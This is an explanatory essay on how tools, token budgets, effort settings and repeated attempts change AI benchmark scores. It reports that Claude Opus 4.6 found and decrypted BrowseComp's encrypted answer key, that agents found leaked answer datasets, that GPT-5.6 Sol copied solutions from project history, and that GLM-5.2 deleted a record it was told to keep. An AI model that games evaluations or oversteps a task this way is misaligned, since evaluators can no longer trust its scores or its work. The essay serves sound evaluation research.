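A well-known argument in 2025 was about whether a model should have to solve problems without tools. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested language models on four kinds of puzzle whose size could be increased step by step. One was Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Models trained to reason at length did better than ordinary models on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds failed completely beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to use fewer reasoning tokens, though they had tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models do not develop general problem-solving abilities.

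The models had to write out every move. To move n disks, a player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. This takes T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1 moves, and since T(1) = 1, T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Each move takes roughly ten tokens to write, and the main reasoning models could produce up to 64,000 tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Fits in 64,000? |
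|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | Yes |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes, with limited room for reasoning |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

Within days Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), with Anthropic's Claude Opus as the first listed author. It argued that the models had reached their output limit, and that some had deliberately cut their answers short because of it. This must be right for 13 disks or more, but accuracy had already collapsed by ten disks, where the list of moves takes up about a sixth of the limit. The reply calculated that the models had room for only seven or eight disks, but its formula grows with the square of the number of moves, as though the model had to repeat the whole list at every step. Lawsen later called the reply a joke that had gone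 viral, and acknowledged mistakes in it.

The reply's other main objection, about the River Crossing puzzle, has held up better. In this puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, yet the test counted the models' answers as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated the River Crossing and Tower of Hanoi experiments. Models solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. On Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could work through the puzzle a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer did not fully explain their failures.

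In the reply, Lawsen also changed the form of the answer by asking models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks. They succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, but Lawsen ran only a few trials. Song, Yue and Zhang made a fuller comparison in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (2025), giving models a Python interpreter or an external scratchpad. With suitable tools, the reasoning models beat their non-reasoning counterparts at every level of difficulty.

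A correct program is not conclusive evidence of reasoning, because Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model may simply remember the solution. If it does, the original failures are poor evidence that the models did not know how to solve the puzzle. In one experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt and performance hardly improved, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the procedure. A small, constant error rate per move would be enough to produce a collapse. If a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time, it solves the puzzle with five disks in 86% of attempts, with eight disks in 28% and with ten disks in fewer than 1%.

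Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) avoided errors through the scaffold alone in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They split a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle into single moves and used several fresh calls of a small model, each given the strategy, to vote on each move. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly without a program to work them out.

The original claim holds only in a narrower form than the paper's title suggests. The reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure in a single stretch of text, even when they had the instructions and enough room, and they tended to cut their thinking short. This weakness matters for any use where a model has to work without tools, but it doesn't show that a system built on the same models could not solve the puzzle.

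### CORE-Bench and the grading problem

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper from its code and data. The agent has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output. Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, reported in *CORE-Bench is solved* (2025) that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold, and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent.

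Kapoor then checked the remaining failures by hand and found that the automatic grading had marked many correct answers wrong. The corrected score was 95%. Of the 53-point increase from the first score, 36 points came with the new scaffold and 17, about a third, came from corrected grading. This split is approximate because the same grading faults may also have lowered the scores of the CORE-Agent runs.

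Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code did not help every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44% to 62%, but Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 51% to 42%. Opus 4.1 went from the best of the three models to the worst, and Opus 4.5 went from worst to best. An evaluator who had used only CORE-Agent would have concluded that Opus 4.5 was worse at this work than the older Opus 4.1, even though Opus 4.5 came close to solving the benchmark with Claude Code.

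The benefit of a scaffold can't be measured once and then added to every model's score, because a newer model may make better use of the freedom a scaffold allows, and its developer may have trained it on tools much like those in the scaffold.

### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

On Humanity's Last Exam, developers often publish one score without tools and another with them. Google reported 37.5% without tools and 45.8% with web search and code execution for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Anthropic reported 40.0% without tools and 53.1% with them for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and 56.8% and 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview that April. Tools added about 8 to 13 points in these cases.

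Opus 4.6 missed 60% of the questions without tools, and its net gain of 13.1 points with tools equals about 22% of those misses. The share is about 18% for Mythos Preview and about 13% for Gemini 3 Pro. Even with a browser and a code interpreter, the models still missed most of the questions they had missed without them. This result is quite unlike the one on ARC-AGI-3, and it makes sense if expert questions usually require understanding that a quick search does not supply.

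Even these pairs do not fully isolate the effect of tools. In Anthropic's tool runs, Opus 4.6 could also compact its context and use up to 3 million tokens on a question, so a larger token budget may account for some of the gain.

### When the model finds the answer key

Web access can also make a score too high, because the questions and answers of many benchmarks are on the internet and a model with a search tool may find them. Han, Mankikar and colleagues measured this in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) by checking the logs of Perplexity's search agents on three benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, for pages from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets. For about 3% of the questions, the agent had found a copy of the dataset with the correct answers. The agents' reasoning often mentioned this.

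When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy fell by about 15% on the affected questions, which is less than half a percentage point over the whole benchmark. Copying on this scale could account for only a small part of an 8-point or 13-point gain from tools. But they blocked only one site, and their further experiments suggested that answers were also leaking from other places. The agents they tested were also much less persistent than those of 2026.

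When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online, the model got 11 answers from leaked benchmark material (*Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, 2026). In nine cases it came across them while searching. In the other two, after a long, fruitless search, it suspected that the question belonged to a benchmark, worked out which one, found the encrypted answer key and wrote code to decrypt it. Anthropic reran the 11 questions with the leaked sources blocked, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

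The effect on the average was tiny in both studies, but it could be much larger on a small benchmark, or on one whose answers people have discussed widely. Blocking a whole site such as Hugging Face may remove legitimate help along with the answers, because the site also hosts documentation and data that a model could properly use. Han and colleagues' 15% may reflect the loss of both. Evaluators can measure the effect more accurately by reading the transcripts and rerunning only the questions where the model saw an answer, as Anthropic did, or by using questions whose answers have never been online.

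## How much do longer reasoning and larger token budgets change the measured result?

Developers often give a model more tokens along with its tools, as Anthropic did when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, so the effect of the budget has to be tested separately. In AISI's 2026 tests of this effect, token budgets above the usual level added about 12 percentage points on two benchmarks and very little on three others. With 20 times the budget, the best models could reliably complete hacking tasks about seven times as long.

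The token budget limits how many tokens a model can use in a whole run, while the reasoning effort setting influences how much it thinks before each reply. A model with a budget of 10 million tokens may stop after 50,000, and a model on high effort may use up a small budget before it has done anything useful. We can therefore learn little about the effect of one setting by testing the other.

### How AISI measured the effect of the budget

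McFadyen and colleagues covered twelve models and seven benchmarks, but not every model was run on every benchmark. The main experiment tested six models on five benchmarks. These models were released between May 2025 and March 2026 and comprised three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5. For the two hacking benchmarks, the study reused earlier AISI runs, which covered ten models on one and five on the other.

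| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Most tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Complete technical jobs on a command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Change existing software so that it passes tests | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Solve expert-level mathematics problems | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench (hard subset) | Respond well in medical conversations | 100 | 10 million |
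| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions, without multiple choice | 100 | 5 million |
| Cyber CTFs ("capture the flag") | Find a hidden string by exploiting a security weakness | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Attack a simulated company network in 32 steps | 1 | 100 million |

Each model made five runs per task in each feedback condition. All runs in the main experiment used one simple scaffold with compaction. The software stopped a run early if a separate model judged that at least three submissions in a row were equivalent.

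These budgets count input as well as output, so a model that rereads a 100,000-token transcript at each of 100 steps uses 10 million tokens on input alone.

To see how scores grow with the budget, McFadyen and colleagues recorded when each run first reached its best score. Let sᵢ be the best score of run i, and bᵢ the number of tokens the run had used when it first got that score. With N runs, the cumulative curve is

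C(b) = (1/N) × (the sum of sᵢ over all runs with bᵢ ≤ b).

Suppose a model tries a task five times. Three runs succeed, after 400,000, 3 million and 8 million tokens, and the other two never succeed. The measured success rate is then 20% with a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% with 5 million and 60% with 10 million.

This method needs only one set of long runs to produce a score for every smaller budget. But because each run is scored on its best answer so far, the curve can't show whether extra tokens make answers worse. It may also understate performance at small budgets. METR (2026) points out that someone with a day to finish a job works differently from someone with a week. A model that knew it had only 1 million tokens might hurry, and do better than the first million tokens of a long run suggest. The curve would then exaggerate the benefit of a larger budget. METR says nobody knows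 how big this effect is in practice.

### What the larger budgets added

McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at each benchmark's usual published budget with the score at their own, much higher limit. The gains below are averages over the six models, and the figures after ± presumably show how much the models differed. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

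| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

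The two large gains are uncertain. On both benchmarks, the spread across models is almost as large as the average gain, so some models gained far more than 12 points and others hardly anything. The FrontierMath figure also comes from only twelve problems, so 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. These problems are public, and the newer models may have seen some of them in training. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 8.3 points without oracle feedback and 15.5 with it. The lower figure is the better guide for users who have no answer key.

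TerminalBench gained little mainly because its budget hardly grew. Its leaderboard limits time instead of tokens, allowing 10 minutes to 3.3 hours per task, with a median of 15 minutes. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits into tokens by counting how many their own runs had used when the time ran out, which gave a range of about 0.9 to 7.3 million. They measured the gain from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens, an increase of only 1.4 times. Per tenfold increase in tokens, TerminalBench gained nearly as much as FrontierMath. An estimate from such a small increase is rough, but all six models were still improving when they reached the limit.

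The choice of starting point also explains why AISI wrote in July 2026 that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, while the June paper found gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 points on them. One million tokens is near the bottom of the paper's usual range, so most of the improvement came below the budget from which the paper measures gains. For SWE-Bench Pro, that budget is above 10 million tokens.

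The 25% also appears to be a relative increase. The July post's 22% for mathematics and academic questions is close to the 23% relative increase in the paper's FrontierMath result, where the average score rose 11.7 points to 62.5%. If the TerminalBench score rose by 25% to its final 65.7%, it gained about 13 points, of which only the last 1.3 came above 7.3 million tokens. For a task that normally gets 15 minutes, the 13-point gain is probably closer to the real elicitation gap.

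Readers often can't tell what token limit was used to get a published score. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that reported results on these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

### When a curve counts as flat

A model's score plateaus when a larger token budget adds almost nothing under the protocol used. McFadyen and colleagues called growth weak if the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points, a rate of 1 point per tenfold increase. By this standard, all ten models were still improving on the Cyber CTFs at 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early and later ones mostly kept improving. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of the five models both levelled off, the oldest apparently because it was stuck and the newest after completing most of the attack.

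The test for a plateau is sensitive to chance. One curve on a 100-task benchmark summarises 500 runs, yet two late successes are enough to make it count as rising, and on FrontierMath a single late success is enough.

Scores can also stay flat as the token limit rises because most runs end before reaching it. On Humanity's Last Exam, 98% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and only 2% used up their tokens, so a higher limit would have made little difference.

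### What newer models do with the tokens

Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement into three parts:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks a model can solve at all. A task counts if at least two separate runs solve it, which excludes most lucky successes.
- **Reliability** is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within a model's reach.
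- **Efficiency** is how few output tokens the model needs to solve those tasks.

Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. Between the oldest and newest models, the estimated chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by 49 points on the Cyber CTFs, 25 on TerminalBench and 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four benchmarks, most of all on the Cyber CTFs, where the newest models needed about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest. On the 27 tasks that every model could solve, the newest needed about 40% as many tokens as the oldest, so differences in which tasks each model solved could explain part of the gap but not all of it.

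Greater reach and reliability contributed more consistently to newer models' gains than efficiency did. Many of their additional successes are on harder tasks, which tend to need long runs. A small token budget cuts those runs off, so it can make progress between generations look slower than it is. It would show newer models' advantage especially well if they only did the same work with fewer tokens. According to AISI, newer models still do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

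### Hacking tasks and time horizons

The effect of the token budget is clearest in hacking evaluations. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported that success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model's success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, and each doubling adds about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per run, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. This pattern can't continue indefinitely, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

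About 8% of AISI's tasks could be solved only with 10 to 50 million tokens. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost $10 on average and never more than $60, which is cheap for an attacker. The evaluator pays much more because measuring a success rate requires several runs of each of many tasks. AISI warned that its samples were large enough to show that scores rise with the budget but too small to determine the exact rates.

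In July, AISI expressed the effect as a change in time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, here 80%. AISI measures length by its estimate of how long a task would take a human expert, and finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models at the time, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

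The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. Among the previous year's models, the best horizons grew about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every five months at the smaller budget, they would double about every three months at the larger one.

The 14-hour figure should be treated with caution because it is longer than any task in the test. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six take 8 hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six in every run, even with 2.5 million tokens. AISI wrote then that it could not calculate horizons without the low token limit, because the models succeeded too often to show where they begin to fail. The July estimates rely on a statistical penalty that keeps the fitted curve from becoming too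 extreme. This makes an estimate possible, but the result probably depends a good deal on the assumed shape of the curve. The evidence that horizons grow with the token budget is much stronger than the evidence for the 14-hour figure.

According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research found a similar effect when it worked with ten security professionals to test OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex on hacking tasks. The length of task the model completed half the time rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million.

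### Longer tasks need more tokens

Small budgets affect time horizons so strongly because tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks, AISI took the cheapest successful run by any model and compared its tokens with the human working time T. The relationship was roughly a power law,

tokens needed ≈ c × Tᵅ, with α between 0.7 and 1.0.

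If the tokens a task needs grow with human completion time raised to the power α, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens when α is 1 and about five times as many when α is 0.7. A fixed budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first, while the model still gets a full attempt at the short ones. The Last Ones, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours, was not completed by any model with fewer than 30 million tokens.

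AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. Under this rule, token use rises much faster than the fitted exponent implies. If an hour's work takes 1 million tokens, the exponent implies that 40 hours should take between 13 and 40 million, far below a billion. The figure for a week may come from MirrorCode, where one model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild a program. The exponent is probably the better guide for tasks of up to several hours, and neither is a good guide for longer ones.

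The exponent also helps test whether tokens are the only limit on a model's performance on long tasks. If they were, 20 times the budget should allow tasks at least 20 times as long, but the horizons in AISI's July post grew only six- or sevenfold. The comparison is rough because the exponent describes the successes that used the fewest tokens, while the horizon requires success 80% of the time. Still, it suggests that other obstacles, such as undetected mistakes, soon limit models on long tasks.

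Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against treating all increases in token use alike. If a model uses 1 million tokens on a one-hour task and 8 million on an eight-hour task, its cost grows in proportion to the length of the work, as a human contractor's would. If it uses 8 million tokens on the one-hour task, it has a better chance of success at eight times the cost. A low token budget stops the model before it can finish the work in the first case, and leaves less room for checking and revision in the second. Both produce an elicitation gap, but the model becomes more expensive relative to a person only in the second case.

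### Beyond the budgets used in training

How much extra tokens help may depend on how the developer trained the model. Developers teach models to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and uses some amount of computation on each attempt. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models that benefit from more computation only up to the amounts they used per task in training from models that keep improving beyond those amounts, an ability Tillman calls compute extrapolation. A model trained with at most 100,000 reasoning tokens per problem would need this ability to benefit from increasing the budget to a million.

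A single unusually long training problem should not count as the limit, because a model learns little from one example. Tillman therefore sets the limit N so that 99% of all the training computation went to tasks that used no more than N each. Two numbers then describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which its performance stops rising. The slope p compares the improvement beyond N with what the curve below N would predict. If f is the curve fitted to performance below N, then at a larger amount of computation x

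performance at x = f(N) + p × [f(x) − f(N)].

Suppose a model scores 50% at N, and its curve up to that point predicts 60% at ten times N. If it actually scores 57%, p is 0.7. If it stays at 50%, p is 0 and the model doesn't extrapolate.

Tillman thinks the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, could not extrapolate, and that developers began to train models that could only in late 2025 or 2026, perhaps only in some fields. This fits AISI's finding that models released since November 2025 make better use of large token budgets in hacking, but the finding doesn't prove it. Outsiders don't know N for any of these models, and the same gain could come from training on longer tasks.

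Evaluators would still like to know which explanation is right. If a model can't extrapolate, there is little point in testing it far beyond N, and the developer could tell the evaluator what N is. A model that extrapolates well may have no practical ceiling, in which case no affordable test will reach its best performance. Tillman expects this to make dangerous capabilities much harder to evaluate.

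### Flat results

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests this is because extra computation helps most when a model can check its work, for example by running code or trying an exploit, and a model writing medical advice has no such check. McFadyen and colleagues also consider that the models may lack the knowledge, the grading may miss improvements, or the scaffold may suit the task badly. The grading was noisy, as even two stronger models that rescored a sample of the answers agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.78.

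Scores can also stay flat because they are already as high as the test allows. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 at five levels of reasoning effort on two software projects, and the scores did not change. On one project, the model initially got 29 of 31 operations correct, which seemed to leave room for improvement. But faults in the checking program had caused the two failures, and after these were fixed, every effort level scored 31, although the highest cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest. Such a result shows only that the test was too easy to detect a benefit from extra reasoning.

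### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In the simplest, the model must count the fruits when you have an apple and an orange, but the prompt also includes irrelevant statements about probability or some Python code. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but with longer reasoning its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on the version with probabilities and to about 80% on the version with code. It tended to consider the simple answer and then return to the distractions.

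Gema and colleagues compared short and long reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, the prompt asked for a set amount of reasoning, such as 1,024 or 4,096 tokens. In the natural version, the model answered each question five times without instructions about length, and the researchers compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped from 70% to 30% as its reasoning got longer in the natural version, but it did not drop in the controlled one.

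This difference matters because a confused model may write more, so the confusion causes both the length and the mistake. On the study's logic puzzles, most models did worse in their longer natural answers, yet several improved when the prompt asked for more reasoning. The natural results are therefore weak evidence that extra reasoning does harm. Claude Opus 4's decline on the counting questions is stronger evidence because it appeared in both the natural and the prompted versions.

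Gema and colleagues designed these questions to provoke the problem, and standard arithmetic benchmarks showed no such decline. OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning on the controlled version with code. When models had to predict grades from data with misleading features, longer reasoning led several to rely on those features, but adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely corrected this. The models are from 2025 and may not represent current ones, but the study shows that a model's longest reasoning does not always produce its best answer.

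### Higher effort settings on current models

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on four benchmarks at different effort levels. Higher effort often raised the total score, but the models also failed some tasks they had solved at lower effort. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 TerminalBench tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high effort, where it failed eight tasks it had previously solved and solved five it had previously failed.

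This is much weaker evidence of harm than it appears, because each model ran each of these tasks only once per effort level. Luck alone would produce losses and gains even if effort made no difference. If 50 tasks each had an 80% chance of success at either setting, a comparison of single runs would show, on average, eight tasks lost and eight gained. GPT-5.6 Sol's 13 changes split eight to five, and if each change were a coin flip, a split at least that uneven would occur more than half the time. Sun and colleagues also ran a smaller study with four runs per task and found such reversals about as often as chance would predict.

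A few losses at higher effort are harder to dismiss. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the open model Inkling solved 16 more questions overall at medium effort than at low effort, but it failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low effort. Transcripts show how extra work can do damage. In one task, GLM-5.2, another open model, had to remove sensitive material from a software project. Its lower-effort run passed, but at maximum effort it did more checking and also rewrote the project's history, deleting a record that the task required it to keep.

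Extra reasoning effort can also inflate a score. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro includes each project's history, which may contain the correct solution. GPT-5.6 Sol looked at that solution in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and in 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. An evaluator who compared effort levels on the original benchmark would have attributed the gain to better reasoning, when part of it came from looking up the solution more often.

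The effort setting also does not reliably control how much a model computes. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning as with low effort, because it took about four times as many steps and reread its transcript at each one. On easy tasks, other models cost up to 42 times as much at the highest setting as at the lowest, with the same result.

Time limits may cause some of the failures at high effort. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 on 25 difficult software tasks at three effort levels. All six runs that exceeded the time limit, and all four that handed in no changes, were at the two higher levels. A model that thinks longer needs more time, so raising its effort without extending the time limit may hide its ability. Chance also had a large effect on the results. Of ten tasks that a model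 had solved at one effort level and failed at another, six were solved at both levels on a second try.

In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), by contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 both completed more tasks at higher effort, partly because fewer of their searches failed. Gemini's cost per solved task barely rose.

Since no single effort level was best for every task, Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest level and retrying at the highest only if an outside check shows that the first answer failed. Compared with using the highest level throughout, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on TerminalBench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. Some of the improvement comes from having a second attempt, because the runs at the highest level had only one.

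## How much does searching over many attempts change the measured result?

Giving a model more attempts at a task raises its score even if no single attempt gets better. A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. In AISI's 2026 tests, splitting a fixed token budget among ten runs raised scores by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, compared with using it all on one run. These gains help a user only if there is a way to identify the successful attempt.

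### Calculating pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (pass@10) is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This rises to 92% with 50 attempts and over 99% with 100.

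Evaluators don't know p and have to estimate it from a limited number of runs. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives answers that are too low on average. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used a standard estimate that avoids this bias. If c of N runs succeeded,

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no success. If 2 of 10 runs succeeded, there are 252 possible groups of five, and 56 of them contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. The simple formula with p = 0.2 would give 67%. This method can't estimate pass@k for any k larger than the number of runs.

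### Why the average success rate misleads

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each task in half of a benchmark on any one attempt, and never solves the tasks in the other half. Its average success rate is 5%. Its pass@10 is 65% on the first half and zero on the second, or 33% overall, and more attempts can never raise the overall figure above 50%. Someone who assumed a 5% success rate on every task would expect 40% after ten attempts and nearly 100% after a hundred.

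Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the formula always overestimates pass@k when it uses a success rate averaged over tasks of unequal difficulty. Extra attempts help little on tasks the model nearly always solves, and not at all on tasks it can't solve. The error can be large. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, had an average success rate of 27% per attempt on 128 competition mathematics problems. The formula then gives 96% for ten attempts, but the actual figure was 61% because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

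A task that a model solves very rarely is hard to distinguish from one it can't solve. For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on 290 problems. GPT-5 solved 29% of them on one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs (pass@32). Going from one attempt to two added 5.4 percentage points, while going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch AI then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's score would level off below 50% with more attempts.

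Those failures rule out there being many more problems that GPT-5 could solve with a few more tries, but there could still be many very hard ones that it would solve only rarely. Epoch AI imagines a problem with ten steps, where the model has a 50% chance of getting each step right. The model would solve it about once in 1,000 attempts and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. It would fail all of its first 132 attempts about 88% of the time. The limit Epoch AI estimated also depended on the model and its tools. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison with web search, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved, and later models have far exceeded the estimated limit.

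### Finding the right attempt

Pass@k measures coverage, the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Someone who needs a single answer also depends on selection, the step of picking a correct attempt from those k.

Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 answers per problem and found that coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, can rise much more than the accuracy of a single chosen answer. On the competition mathematics problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 answers to 98.4% with 10,000. They also chose one answer per problem by majority vote, which takes the most common answer, and with a reward model, which is trained to score answers. Over the same range, the accuracy of the method that improved most rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

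Coverage is much more useful when answers can be checked automatically. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with tests for each fix, Brown and colleagues raised an open model's score from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%.

On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as the number of attempts, k, grows. The average across problems improves much more slowly, which *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes to the many problems with very low success rates, some of which need thousands of attempts. Coverage therefore keeps rising slowly long after the easier problems are solved.

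Voting stops improving because more votes only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time, one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. The right answer sometimes wins a vote among three attempts by luck, but it almost never wins a vote among 1,000, even though 20 attempts are enough for a 99% chance that it appears at least once. Bay and Yearick found a similar gap in data from a small Llama model that tried 500 mathematics problems 256 times each. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, while voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts.

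Selection therefore needs information beyond the answers. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) lists code execution, tests and proof checking among the possible sources of this information. Agents have the same difficulty. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models on general tasks and found that a persistent "verification gap" between producing a solution and committing to it limited the benefit of parallel attempts.

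The gap can be much smaller for recent agents. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used five recorded runs on each of 89 TerminalBench tasks. At least one run had succeeded on 86 of them. A language model that scored the transcripts picked a successful run on 74 tasks, and a new system that inspected the resulting files and ran its own checks did so on 80. The choice mattered on only 36 tasks, because on the others all five runs had succeeded or all five had failed. The 80 may be somewhat too high, because the new system could leave several runs tied for first place and got credit if any of them had succeeded. The system also flagged solutions that the benchmark's own checker had wrongly passed, so the 86 may be too high as well.

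### Checkers that make mistakes

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) warned that unit tests and language-model judges accept some wrong answers, and that this undermines the strategy of trying again until something passes. Iyengar gives an exact formula for the effect. Let τ be the probability that the checker accepts a right answer and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Each attempt then passes the check with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the system submits one of the accepted answers at random, its chance of being right after N attempts is

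(τp / s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ].

The bracketed term approaches 1 as N grows, so the success rate cannot exceed τp / s, the share of accepted answers that are right. The table applies the formula to a model with p = 0.05 and a checker that accepts 90% of right answers.

| Attempts | Coverage | Success if the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers | Success if it accepts 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
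| 10 | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| 100 | 99% | 32% | 82% |

The two checkers perform equally well with one attempt, but the better one more than doubles the success rate with a hundred. An evaluation with few attempts is therefore a poor way to estimate how much a better checker would help.

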